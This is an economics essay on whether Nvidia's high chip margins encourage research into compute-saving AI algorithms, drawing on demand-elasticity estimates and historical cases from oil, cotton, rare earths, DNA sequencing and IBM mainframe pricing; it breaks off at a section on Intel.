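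### Which side of one AI is on

Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, argued that algorithmic progress would increase spending on compute. He did not rely on Jevons. Most studies of energy, he noted, find that rebound is too weak to raise total use, while greater efficiency in water markets has often increased consumption. For Barnett, the question was whether AI can replace other things people pay for, above all human labour. If it can do so easily, the elasticity of substitution is above one, and cheaper AI will attract a larger share of total spending. (While compute is a small part of the economy, this elasticity and the price elasticity of compute demand are nearly equal.)

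Barnett described two ways better algorithms could increase spending. They make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them in place of other inputs. They also make very large training runs more attractive by raising the capability a developer can expect from them. He thought the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model would keep working at larger scales and so have this second effect, but that distillation would not.

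When Barnett wrote, wages made up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so compute spending could grow a hundredfold if AI came to replace labour in general. But he also described a case in which AI stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot and nearly everyone already had one. A method that halved the compute needed would then mainly reduce compute use.

The history of computing offers some support for both cases. Barnett cites a series by the economist William Nordhaus in which the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, which suggests that demand was elastic. After the dot-com crash the share fell, although computing kept getting cheaper. Barnett attributes this to consumers having already bought most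 of the devices they could use. If he is right, the elasticity can fall from above one to below one as a market matures, so an estimate from the market's early years may not hold later.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek said it had built a strong model in two months for less than $6 million and its app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Analysts at the investment firm Cantor attributed the fall to fears that spending on GPUs had peaked, but they disagreed with those fears and expected "the AI industry wanting more compute, not less". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total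 demand for it.

Part of the fall in Nvidia's shares may have reflected a fear of Chinese competition, which has little to do with the elasticity of demand. But McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reports that shares in two power companies also fell, Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter. Power companies earn nothing from Nvidia's margin, so the fall in their shares suggests that investors expected data centres to run fewer chips, as they would if efficiency improved and demand was inelastic.

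Nvidia reported in February 2025 that its data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion for the quarter that ended the day before the crash. That revenue rose to $62.3 billion in the same quarter a year later and to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about three times the pre-crash figure. Investors who sold because they expected chip spending to peak were wrong about spending, but they may still have been right about the elasticity.

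### Why rising spending does not settle the question

An elasticity describes how much demand for compute changes when only its cost changes. But after January 2025, models also became able to work for longer on harder tasks, companies found uses for them, and investors provided far more money. Each change would have increased demand even if the cost of effective compute had stayed the same.

We can learn little from the sales figures, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose algorithmic efficiency tripled during 2025, while a dollar of chips bought 91% more performance, as Epoch AI estimates. The cost of effective compute would have fallen by a factor of about 5.7. Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, a crude measure of total spending on compute, rose by 75%. The table shows how much demand must have shifted for reasons other than the lower cost to produce that rise.

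| Elasticity | Spending change from lower cost alone | Shift in demand needed to match sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% fall | 4.2-fold increase |
| 1 | No change | 75% increase |
| 1.5 | 2.4-fold increase | 27% fall |

All three elasticities are consistent with the same sales. The last one looks least likely, because it would require underlying demand for AI to have shrunk in 2025. But if Nvidia could not make enough chips, buyers wanted more than it sold, and a high elasticity is still possible. New methods also take time to spread, so the cost of effective compute may have fallen by less than assumed in the calculation.

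Barnett's main evidence has the same weakness. He points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving, and concludes that better algorithms don't reduce spending. The trend refutes the idea that algorithmic progress always lowers investment, but it can't show whether spending would have risen even faster with worse algorithms. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats the Jevons paradox as directly applicable to AI and similarly attributes an "explosion of demand" to DeepSeek's low prices, though demand was growing for other reasons too.

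Better evidence comes from cases where the price changed and little else did. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host gets more requests than another. The paper compares hosts of the same model on the same day, controls for each host's lasting advantages, and measures how token use responded to price changes. Its preferred estimate is that a 1% price cut raises a host's token sales by 1.11%.

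That looks like an elasticity just above one, but the figure includes customers who switched hosts without adding to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that it is probably below one in the short run. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

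The sales of a single model can be a misleading guide to how total demand for AI responds to price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that during discounts in the summer of 2026, daily token use rose 5.6-fold for OpenAI's Terra model and 13.8-fold for its Luna model, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Most of the market share Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. A developer whose sales jump after a price cut may conclude that demand for AI is highly elastic when it has mainly taken customers from a rival.

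Both studies measure demand for tokens, but compute is only part of what token users pay for. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to evaluate work, argues that the relevant cost is the cost of a usable result, which includes integrating the AI system and having people check its output. Suppose compute makes up 30% of the cost of an automated service, and a 1% fall in the price of that service increases its use by 2%. A 1% fall in the cost of compute then lowers the price of the service by 0.3% and increases its use by only 0.6%, so demand for compute has an elasticity of 0.6 even though demand for the service has an elasticity of 2. If AI systems take over the checking as well, compute's share of the cost will grow, and demand for compute will become more elastic.

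Monopoly theory suggests the opposite. A textbook monopolist with a 75% margin faces a demand elasticity of 1.33, meaning that a 1% rise in its chip prices cuts its chip sales by 1.33%. If chips make up about 45% of the cost of a chip-hour, that price rise adds 0.45% to the cost, so the elasticity of demand for compute would have to be about 3 for chip sales to fall that much. A pure monopoly markup would therefore discourage efficiency research. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Nvidia is not a pure monopolist. When its prices rise, some buyers switch to TPUs or other chips, which makes demand for Nvidia's products more elastic than demand for compute.

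### Short-run and long-run demand

Demirer and colleagues accept that demand for AI could be elastic over several years even if it is inelastic from day to day, because companies need time to redesign their products around cheaper AI and new companies need time to appear. Energy shows a similar difference. Hémous and Olsen report that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is very low in the short run, but that energy's share of spending is constant in the long run, which implies an elasticity of about one.

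AI customers' behaviour is at least consistent with a higher long-run elasticity. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Many customers spent at least part of the saving on more capable models and more tokens.

The value of a new method to a developer depends on how elastic demand is while the method remains useful. An engineer tuning software for a chip that will be replaced in two years can mostly ignore the products that high prices keep other companies from launching. Demand over those two years is probably inelastic, so a sudden price rise such as Nvidia's for 2027 could well make the work more valuable. An algorithm used for a decade earns most of its return after the market has had time to grow or shrink. If long-run demand is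 elastic, a persistently high margin keeps that market smaller and reduces the reward for inventing the algorithm.

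## How buyers responded to costly oil, cotton, rare earths and DNA sequencing

Economists have found that when oil, cotton and rare earths each became expensive, inventors responded, usually within a few years. Many of their inventions helped buyers switch to a different input. There is less evidence that high prices led people to use the expensive one more efficiently.

### Energy prices and American patents

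The oil crises of the 1970s kept energy expensive for about a decade. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, compared energy prices with American patents from 1970 to 1994 for technologies that supply energy, such as solar power, or save it, such as reusing industrial waste heat. Solar patent applications rose almost at once, from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

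*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) measures each technology's share of successful patent applications by Americans, because changes in patent law or the economy can raise or lower all patenting. It relates this share to a weighted average of current and past energy prices, on the assumption that inventors judge future prices by past ones. It also controls for the usefulness of earlier discoveries, measured by the rate at which later patents cite them. The long-run elasticity is 0.354, so a lasting 10% rise in energy prices increases the share of energy patents by about 3.5%, and a doubling increases it by about 28%. The weights on past prices imply that half of the response comes within four years.

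The result depends heavily on the control for earlier discoveries. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy patenting, because patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that inventors had used up the most promising ideas, and later inventors did cite the newer energy patents less often. But the peak could have come from a short burst of enthusiasm that faded. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* that national data reflect economic shocks that affect both energy prices and research.

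Some of the early patents may have needed little new research. In a draft with the same title as the published paper, Popp (1999) suggested that inventors took existing ideas for new energy sources "off the shelf" when high prices made them worth selling.

*The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), also by Popp, matched energy patents to 13 energy-intensive industries and estimated how much energy the inventions saved. About two-thirds of the fall in energy use after a price rise came from companies substituting other inputs for energy with the technology they already had. The other third came from new technology induced by the higher price.

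*The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) estimated the rate and direction of innovation from the characteristics of appliances on sale, such as air conditioners and gas water heaters, instead of from patents. Energy prices had no effect on the overall rate of innovation, but they did affect its direction for some products. According to Hémous and Olsen, changes in air conditioner technology worked against energy efficiency in the 1960s, when energy was cheap, and in favour of it after the price shocks of the 1970s.

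If AI research works the same way, expensive chips could lead developers to do more efficiency research and less of something else, such as collecting better training data, without doing more research overall. Whether capability would then grow faster depends on what they gave up.

### When buyers can switch

Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because governments tax fuel differently. Aghion and colleagues used these differences to avoid the problem with national data. They studied 3,412 firms with patents on car technology from 1986 to 2005, counting only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. They calculated a fuel price for each firm by averaging national prices. The average gave more weight to a country if its economy was large or if the firm had sought many patents there before 1986, which suggests that the firm expected to sell there. A rise in German fuel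 tax therefore raises the fuel price calculated for Volkswagen more than the one for Toyota.

A 10% higher fuel price led to almost 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars in the following year, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. The combustion-engine patents include inventions that make those engines burn less fuel, which Aghion and colleagues call "grey". These are the closest equivalent to an algorithm that needs less compute on the same chips. The estimated rise in grey patents alone was only about 3% (an elasticity of 0.28), and Hémous (2024), one of the researchers, describes it as not statistically significant in the lecture *Green Innovation*.

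Their theory allows for such a weak response. Expensive fuel makes each litre saved more valuable (Acemoglu's price effect), but it also reduces the number of fuel-burning cars people buy (his market-size effect). The market-size effect is stronger when drivers can easily switch to another kind of car.

The firm-specific fuel price is only a proxy, since it uses old patent filings to estimate where a firm expected its customers to be. Drivers pay for the fuel, so car makers respond to what drivers will pay for better fuel economy. An AI developer pays for its own compute and benefits directly from using less, so developers might respond more strongly than car makers did.

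Electricity generation provides some contrary evidence. Hémous and Olsen describe a 2015 study by Noailly and Smeets, which used a similar method and found that higher fossil-fuel prices led to many more patents on fossil-fuel technology, because inventors worked on using the fuel more efficiently. The results may differ because a power company cannot quickly replace its plants, so it has to get more from the ones it owns.

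The most detailed evidence of inventors helping buyers switch comes from the British cotton industry. In 1860 Britain imported 77% of its raw cotton from the United States. The American Civil War began the next year, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and the output of British mills fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which rose from 7% of the cotton they used in 1860 to 59% in 1862. But Indian cotton was dirty and had short fibres, and existing machines could not easily remove its small seeds without damaging the cotton.

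In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) collected British patents from 1855 to 1876. Three kinds of machine mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the compressed fibres; and carding machines, which remove dirt. During the American Civil War, patents on these machines roughly tripled relative to 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fibre. They peaked in 1863, and by 1867 their share of patents was back near its pre-war level. Patents on weaving and finishing did not increase.

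Small changes came sooner than new machines. Patents on carding machines rose first, since engineers could modify equipment that the mills already owned. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. Gin patents peaked later, in 1863 or 1864. Dobson & Barlow had apparently made no gins before the war, and then went through four designs in four years.

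Hanlon also checked whether mills became more efficient, using a source from the period that recorded how much raw cotton they wasted. Mills wasted an estimated 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866 to 1868, a reduction of 19% to 30%. The estimate assumes that Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste between 1860 and 1862. Waste of other cotton, most of it American, stayed at about 10%, even though the price of every variety had risen sharply during the war and mills had good reason to waste less of it too.

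Inventors had instead made Indian cotton more useful, and its price reflected this. It became cheaper relative to American cotton at the start of the war, as expected when it became more plentiful. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874 even though Indian cotton remained plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low because inventors had little reason to design machines for such small sources of supply.

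Hanlon's comparison has only three groups of machines on one side, which limits its precision. The tripling is statistically significant even under Hanlon's most cautious test. The increase is similar in size among patents valuable enough that their owners paid to renew them after three years, but it is not statistically significant under that test.

In AI, the equivalent of a better gin for Indian cotton would be software that makes Google's TPUs or AMD's chips easier to use. Expensive Nvidia chips could encourage a great deal of work on such software. It would save developers money and make the rival chips more valuable, but it would not reduce the amount of compute that models need.

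### When buyers cannot easily switch

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities in products such as magnets, batteries and catalysts. They are often hard to replace. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009, and in July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level, depending on the metal, and stayed high for about five years. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

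Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, collected about 30,000 patents worldwide that mention rare earths. They used a language model to identify patents that improved the use of rare earths or replaced them, and to match each one to an industry. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each metal it used and how hard that metal was to replace.

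Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Within China, where rare earths were still plentiful, the effect was close to zero. This difference helps rule out the explanation that the growth of electric cars and wind power increased rare-earth research everywhere. The surge in patents also disappeared after 2015, when the restrictions ended. Exports from more exposed industries outside China even grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster than those from other industries.

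The rare earths case best supports the argument about chip margins. A near-monopolist made an essential input expensive, and its customers developed technology that avoided much of the problem. In the economic model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, new technology prevented almost all of the loss that other countries would have suffered. The model's elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is also well below one in many industries, and Acemoglu's theory predicts that scarcity encourages input-saving research when this elasticity is low.

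But the patent count includes both inventions that use rare earths more efficiently and inventions that replace them. For example, the Korean company Daesung Electric patented a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet, citing the high price of rare earths. Alfaro and colleagues treat such inventions as an extreme form of saving, which is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the 7.4% does not show how much better companies became at using rare earths. The language model also applied a broad standard for improvement, accepting a patent for a golf-ball rubber blend made with a neodymium catalyst.

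The 7.4% also compares more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so it does not show how much total research increased. Customers also had reason to fear that China would restrict exports again, as it did in 2025, so some may have wanted to avoid depending on China whatever prices it charged.

### DNA sequencing

The market for DNA sequencing resembles the AI chip market more closely. Illumina has supplied most of the world's sequencing machines and the chemicals they use for years, and its gross margin was close to 70% for much of the 2010s. Many of its customers were scientists who could invent methods that required less sequencing, and several of these methods became common.

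Laboratories can pool samples by attaching a short DNA tag to each one, sequencing many in a single run, and using software to sort the results by tag. Sequencing machines read DNA in short, random fragments, and a high-quality human genome usually covers each position about 30 times to catch errors. Researchers can instead sequence at low depth, covering each position only a few times, and fill the gaps with imputation, a statistical method that infers missing letters from other people's genomes. At a depth of four instead of 30, the same amount of sequencing covers 7.5 times as many people. Targeted panels save even more by sequencing only selected genes. Even a panel that covers every protein-coding region reads less than 2% of the genome.

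Scientists adopted these methods at least partly to save money. The 1000 Genomes Project, an international effort that began in 2008 to catalogue human genetic variation, sequenced most of its participants at low depth because sequencing so many people at high depth would have cost too much. The project used the savings to include more people, which is a form of rebound.

It is much harder to show that Illumina's margin was the cause. By 2007 researchers were already tagging and pooling samples on machines from a competitor, 454 Life Sciences. The methods then spread while the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from millions of dollars to around $1,000 in about a decade. Cheaper sequencing even encouraged pooling, since a single run began to produce much more data than a small sample needed. Panels also let cancer laboratories read a few genes at very high depth, which helps them find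 rare mutations.

A convincing test would compare similar laboratories that paid different prices for the same sequencing at the same time. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence that high margins led to these methods is only suggestive.

### What carries over to AI chips

Nvidia's margin is more like a fuel tax than like a blockade or an export quota, because it raises the price without reducing the amount available. The car study is therefore the most relevant of the three strongest tests, and it found the least evidence of thrift. The cotton and rare-earth shocks are more like American export controls on chips for China. Unlike a government imposing a wartime blockade, a supplier that wants to keep its customers also has a reason to hold prices below the level at which substitutes become attractive.

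The price changes were also far larger than any Nvidia is likely to impose. The server price rise planned for 2027 might add 9% to the cost of a chip-hour. If compute-saving research responded as energy patents did in Popp's study, it would increase by about 3%, and it would take almost four years for half of that increase to occur. Compute is also becoming cheaper overall, and a high margin only slows the fall. Of these cases, only sequencing involved an input that was rapidly becoming cheaper.

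AI developers could respond faster than the inventors of the 1970s. Rewriting the software that runs on a chip is like altering a carding machine, because the developer already has the equipment and can use the improvement immediately. A new training method is more like a new gin and probably takes longer. If it takes four years, developers will have moved to newer chips by then.

Patent counts would be a poor measure of how AI developers respond to expensive chips. Most patents have little commercial value, and developers often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them. A measure like Hanlon's figures on wasted cotton would be better. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they have no comparison group like Hanlon's American cotton.

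The largest difference between AI and these cases is that AI developers have to test new training methods on the expensive chips themselves. By contrast, an engineer could test a new gin with a small amount of cotton, and inventing a better heat pump takes little oil. Even in sequencing, scientists can test a low-depth method cheaply by taking a genome already sequenced at high depth and discarding most of the data.

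## Programming under IBM's dominance of mainframes

IBM's customers in the 1960s and 1970s worked hard to save memory and machine time, but so did the customers of cheaper rivals. IBM's high prices more clearly led other companies to copy its equipment or lease out its machines for less.

### IBM's share, prices and profits

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers that each served a whole organisation) designed so that small and large models could run the same programs. It dominated the market for the rest of the decade. IBM's market share, like Nvidia's, depends on the measure. *System Error* (Levy and Welzer, 1985) puts it at 50% of the American revenue of the hundred largest data-processing companies in 1968 and 37% in 1972, but at 74% of mainframe sales in 1983.

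Much of the evidence on IBM's margins comes from lawsuits. Tech Monitor reported in 1987, during a suit by a small company that upgraded IBM mainframes, that IBM aimed for a gross manufacturing margin of 75% to 80% and a pre-tax profit of 30%. The small company's technicians found that two IBM upgrades used the same parts, although IBM charged $400,000 to $600,000 for one and about $1.5 million for the other. IBM apparently set its prices by what a faster machine was worth to the customer, though customers also had to return different old parts for each upgrade.

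That gross margin is about as high as Nvidia's. But if the targets are right, research, selling, support and other overheads took 45 to 50 cents of every dollar of sales, so IBM could have cut its prices by only about 30% before making a loss.

Rivals' prices provide a second measure. Levy and Welzer collected three studies that compared the prices of IBM's mainframes with those of other makers, adjusting for features such as speed and memory size. IBM charged 30% to 40% more than its rivals in 1967, 10% to 35% more in 1971, and 20% less in 1981 to 1983. At the 1967 premium, a customer could have saved about a quarter of IBM's price by choosing an equivalent machine from another maker. Many stayed with IBM because switching meant converting their programs and retraining their staff.

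Levy and Welzer blame the premium on the US government, which sued IBM for monopolisation in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. They argue that a company has less reason to defend its market share with low prices if it expects a court to reduce that share. But their earliest estimate is from 1967, the year the government began its investigation, so they have no estimate from before the investigation for comparison. IBM may also have cut its prices later because new rivals were selling computers that could run IBM's software.

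Whatever its cause, the premium meant that IBM's customers paid much more than its rivals' customers for similar machines at the same time. If IBM's margin was the reason for careful programming, IBM's customers should also have programmed more carefully. The comparison is imperfect because IBM's high prices probably allowed its rivals to charge more too.

### Paying for machine time

IBM preferred to rent out its machines. According to the US Department of Justice, the government's 1952 complaint alleged that IBM refused to sell its tabulating machines, which processed punched cards before computers did. In *IBM Rental Practice*, Strickland recalls that the IBM 1401, a business computer that preceded System/360, rented for at least $2,500 a month and often for $6,000 to $10,000. The rent covered 176 hours of use, recorded by a meter, and customers paid extra for any additional hours. System/360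 computers also had meters, according to *Iconic consoles of IBM System/360* (2019).

Strickland and several former colleagues think that extra hours cost 40% of the basic rate, though they don't fully trust their memories. At that rate, a customer paying $10,000 a month would have paid about $57 for each of the first 176 hours and $23 for each hour after that. Cutting a program's running time by 20 hours a month would have saved $460 a month for a customer well over 176 hours and nothing for one below it. The meter also stopped whenever the processor was waiting, for example for an operator to respond, so customers paid nothing extra for idle time, even if it kept the machine occupied into the evening.

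IBM began to drop these charges in 1971. Customers on one-year or two-year leases could use the equipment as much as they liked, according to Datapro's *IBM System/370* (1975), a price list for the successor to System/360. An extra hour of machine time cost them nothing, however large IBM's margin was. Faster programs saved money only if they let the customer put off renting a larger machine. Nobody seems to have measured whether programmers became less careful as a result.

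AI developers that own Nvidia chips or rent them on multi-year contracts are in a similar position, though during the 2026 shortage they usually had another use for any chip-hour they saved.

### Hardware costs and programmers' pay

Saving machine time took programmers' time, and by around 1970 programming may have cost more than the machines. In *Computer Software*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Armerding (1968) wrote that the cost of developing and maintaining software was approaching that of hardware and had perhaps passed it. Bemer (1969), who worked for IBM's rival General Electric, estimated in *Straightening Out Programming Languages* that the world had invested $36 billion in programs, compared with $24 billion in installed hardware.

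The best-known figures came from a 1973 chart by the software engineer Barry Boehm, which showed software growing from a small part of computing budgets in 1955 to a forecast 90% in 1985. The Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023) traced the chart to a study for the US Air Force. Boehm's examples were large government projects, such as a military command system with $722 million of software and $50 million to $100 million of hardware. In 1982 Harvey Cragon objected that the split between hardware and software spending in several major computer markets had not changed since the early 1970s. Cragon argued that software dominated the cost of one-off systems but could be a far smaller share when many installations used the same program.

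Boehm advised buyers not to skimp on hardware. Programming costs rose steeply once a program needed more than about 85% of a machine's speed and memory, because programmers then had to work hard to make it fit. Boehm calculated that buyers would usually minimise their total costs by choosing a machine at least 50% to 100% larger than they strictly needed, though the data were rough.

IBM's premium might have had little effect on such a decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose a computer costs $1 million and its software costs $2 million, and that making the software fit on the computer would add 50%, or $1 million, to the cost of programming. By a rule of thumb of the time, a computer's price rose with the square root of its capacity, so one with twice the capacity would cost 41% more, an extra $410,000. Without IBM's premium of about a third, the extra cost would be about $310,000.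 At either price, buying the larger computer costs less than making the software fit on the smaller one.

The premium would matter more if the two options cost nearly the same, or if many machines ran the same program. A team that spends $1 million to save 10% of the cost of a $1 million computer wastes most of its money, but the same percentage saved on a thousand such computers is worth $100 million. AI developers are much closer to the case with a thousand computers.

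### How programmers saved memory and machine time

Programs were often too large to fit in memory. The smallest model of System/360, the Model 20, came with as little as 4 kilobytes, enough for about two pages of plain text. When a program didn't fit, its author divided it into overlays, sections that took turns in the same part of memory. Programmers also used overlays on other makers' computers, including the PDP-11, a much cheaper minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation. A PDP-11 program could address only 64 kilobytes at a time, so it might need overlays even on a machine with plenty of memory.

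Many programmers also wrote in assembly language, in which each line usually corresponds to one machine instruction, because early compilers often produced larger and slower programs. IBM wrote most of System/360's operating system this way. Burroughs, a rival, designed its B5000 of 1961 for programs in ALGOL, a higher-level language. Its customers could avoid assembly language mainly because the hardware suited ALGOL, not because Burroughs charged less.

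The habit of writing years with two digits came from punched cards. A standard card had 80 columns, one for each character, and a four-digit year would have taken two more of them. Early computers used the same cards, and programmers kept the habit. In 1979, memory was still expensive enough to give them some reason to continue. *IBM System/370*, a price list from that year, lists each of the first few 32-kilobyte memory additions to a small mainframe at $2,350, or about 7 cents a byte. Dropping two digits from 10,000 dates in memory would have saved about $1,400. But most records were on tape and disks, which were cheaper, and two-digit years also had to be fixed in programs on rival makers' computers before 2000.

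To save machine time, operators collected jobs into batches and ran them one after another, so the computer did not stand idle while the next user prepared. But Montgomery's article *Computer Time Sharing*, published by the US Forest Service, describes engineers who waited hours or even days for calculations that took the computer very little time. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once through terminals, with the machine switching rapidly between them. The switching took up processing time, so time-sharing was partly a way of using machine time to save people's time. It also let many customers share the cost of an expensive computer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an early system on an IBM machine, and Dartmouth College built one on General Electric computers.

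Virtual memory made overlays largely unnecessary. The computer automatically moved parts of a program between memory and slower storage, so programmers could write as if memory were much larger. This saved them a great deal of work but used some extra processing time. The Atlas computer at the University of Manchester had virtual memory in 1962, and Burroughs offered a form of it soon afterwards. IBM brought it into widespread use only with System/370, in the 1970s. Because virtual memory began on other makers' machines, it is very unlikely to have been a response to IBM's margin.

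Tandem, another rival, was still calculating when to save memory in the mid-1980s. Slashdot's *Memory vs. Disk vs. CPU* recalls a report for the company which concluded that data were worth keeping in memory if a program needed them at least every five minutes. The rule compares the price of memory with the price of fetching data from disk, so the threshold stays at five minutes if a supplier doubles both prices. An equal margin on all hardware therefore gives programmers no reason to use less memory and more disk, or the reverse. It only makes hardware more expensive relative to programmers' time.

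Programmers thus used most of these techniques, or close equivalents, on both IBM's and its rivals' machines. IBM's premium may have led its customers to use them somewhat more, but without it IBM's computers would have been only about a quarter cheaper. Small memories, slow processors and the high price of all computers are enough to explain why the techniques existed.

### Copied equipment and cheaper leases

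The response to IBM's prices is easier to see among its competitors. Tape drives, disk drives, printers and other peripherals made up 50% to 75% of the price of a computer system, according to the federal district court in *Telex Corp. v. International Business Machines Corp* (1973). In 1966 Telex began selling plug-compatible tape drives, meaning that a customer could unplug IBM's drive and plug in Telex's. Designing the connection cost Telex only $42,000. Its US data-processing revenue grew from $870,000 in fiscal 1967 to $56.8 million in fiscal 1971. By the time of the trial, about 100 companies made plug-compatible equipment.

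Telex could undercut IBM on peripherals even though IBM estimated that Telex's manufacturing costs were 10% to 15% higher than its own, which suggests that IBM's margin on them was large. But part of that margin paid for work that Telex did not have to do, because Telex mostly copied IBM's designs and its products depended on IBM's system software, which took up about 30% of IBM's development spending.

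IBM responded by cutting its own prices. In September 1970 it offered a set of three disk drives for $1,550 a month, compared with $2,875 for the older drives and their separate control unit, and still expected a profit of more than 20%. The following year it offered discounts of 8% and 16% to customers who signed one-year and two-year leases on certain peripherals. The district court found these tactics predatory and awarded Telex $259.5 million. The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that judgment in *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1975) and called IBM's conduct valid competition. In June 1971 competitors had only about 14% of the market for disk and tape drives that worked with IBM computers, so IBM cut its prices while it still had most of that market.

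Leasing companies bought $2.6 billion of IBM's System/360 hardware at full price and rented it to users for less than IBM charged. IBM's rents were high compared with its sale prices. In the 1979 price list, a small System/370 processor cost $78,150 to buy or $2,712 a month to rent on a short lease, so less than three years' rent equalled the purchase price. A leasing company that expected to rent out the machine for six years could charge far less. The leasing company Itel claimed in a 1975 advertisement in the trade magazine Datamation that IBM charged almost twice as much for a comparable system.

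In 1969 IBM also announced that it would charge separately for much of its software, which it had previously included in the price of its machines. This made it easier for independent software companies to compete, because customers could now compare their prices with IBM's. Like cheaper disk drives, the change lowered the cost of computing without requiring anyone to write more efficient code.

### Software charges based on peak use

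IBM's later software charges allow a more direct test of the argument about margins. Another copy of a program costs IBM almost nothing to make, so nearly the whole charge is margin, though that margin also has to cover development and support. Sharma and Gupta (2019) list the monthly charges for this software among the largest items in a mainframe budget in *Are You Using the Right 4-Hour Rolling Average?*.

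IBM originally set the charges by the full capacity of the machine, so a more efficient program saved nothing unless the customer moved to a smaller computer. Under a newer system, which IBM's *Sub-Capacity for Z Software* dates to April 2002, customers could pay for the capacity they used at their busiest time instead. IBM's *Planning for Sub-Capacity Pricing* (2024) explains the calculation:

1. IBM measures each partition (a section of a mainframe that works like a separate computer) in MSUs, or millions of service units, a measure of processing capacity.
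2. For every hour of the month, it takes the partition's average use over the previous four hours.
3. For each software product, it adds up these averages across all the partitions on the machine where the product runs. The highest hourly total of the month determines the charge.

In IBM's example, one partition peaks at 60 MSUs in the first hour, and another peaks at 80 in the second, when the first has fallen to 55. The operating system runs in both, so its peak is 135 MSUs rather than 140, the sum of the separate peaks.

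This invented example shows what customers gain from more efficient code. A bank's mainframe uses 80 MSUs during eight working hours and 20 during the other sixteen. A report adds 80 MSUs for two hours in the early afternoon. The busiest four-hour period then contains two hours at 80 and two at 160, an average of 120. The bank can rewrite the report to use half as much processing, run it at night, or do both. The table assumes a simple charge of $100 per MSU.

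| | Billed peak (MSUs) | Processing per day (MSU-hours) | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 120 | 1,120 | $12,000 |
| Rewritten report | 100 | 1,040 | $10,000 |
| Original report, run at night | 80 | 1,120 | $8,000 |
| Rewritten report, run at night | 80 | 1,040 | $8,000 |

Running the report at night saves twice as much money as rewriting it, although the mainframe does as much work as before. Once the report runs at night, rewriting it saves no more money. The charge therefore gives the bank a strong reason to make code efficient only if that code runs at the peak.

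IBM introduced an alternative in May 2019. Customers who choose it pay for their total processing over the year, whenever it takes place (Baker, 2019, *And now for something completely different*). Under such a contract the bank would gain nothing by moving the report, but rewriting it would cut total processing by about 7%. A supplier can therefore encourage different kinds of saving at the same margin, depending on how it measures use.

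Customers try to lower their peaks, and a small industry helps them. BMC, which sells mainframe software, tells developers that their code affects the four-hour average and that lowering this average saves their employer money. In *R4HA Tuning*, the consultancy Mainframe Licensing Experts advises customers to find the job that set each month's peak and move it to a quieter time. It also suggests capping the capacity a partition can use and moving suitable work to special processors that IBM leaves out of the calculation.

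These firms have an interest in making the savings sound large, and independent measurements are scarce. But the consultancy's advice fits the example well. Moving a job or putting it on another processor can lower the bill without reducing computing, and a cap mainly slows work at the busiest times. Tuning code does reduce computing, but for many customers it is probably not the easiest way to save money.

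## Software efficiency when Intel dominated personal computers

Intel sold most of the world's PC processors at high margins for decades, yet much PC software became larger and slower. Processors improved so fast that waiting for a new one was usually cheaper than rewriting a program, and software companies didn't pay for their customers' processors.

### Intel's share and margin

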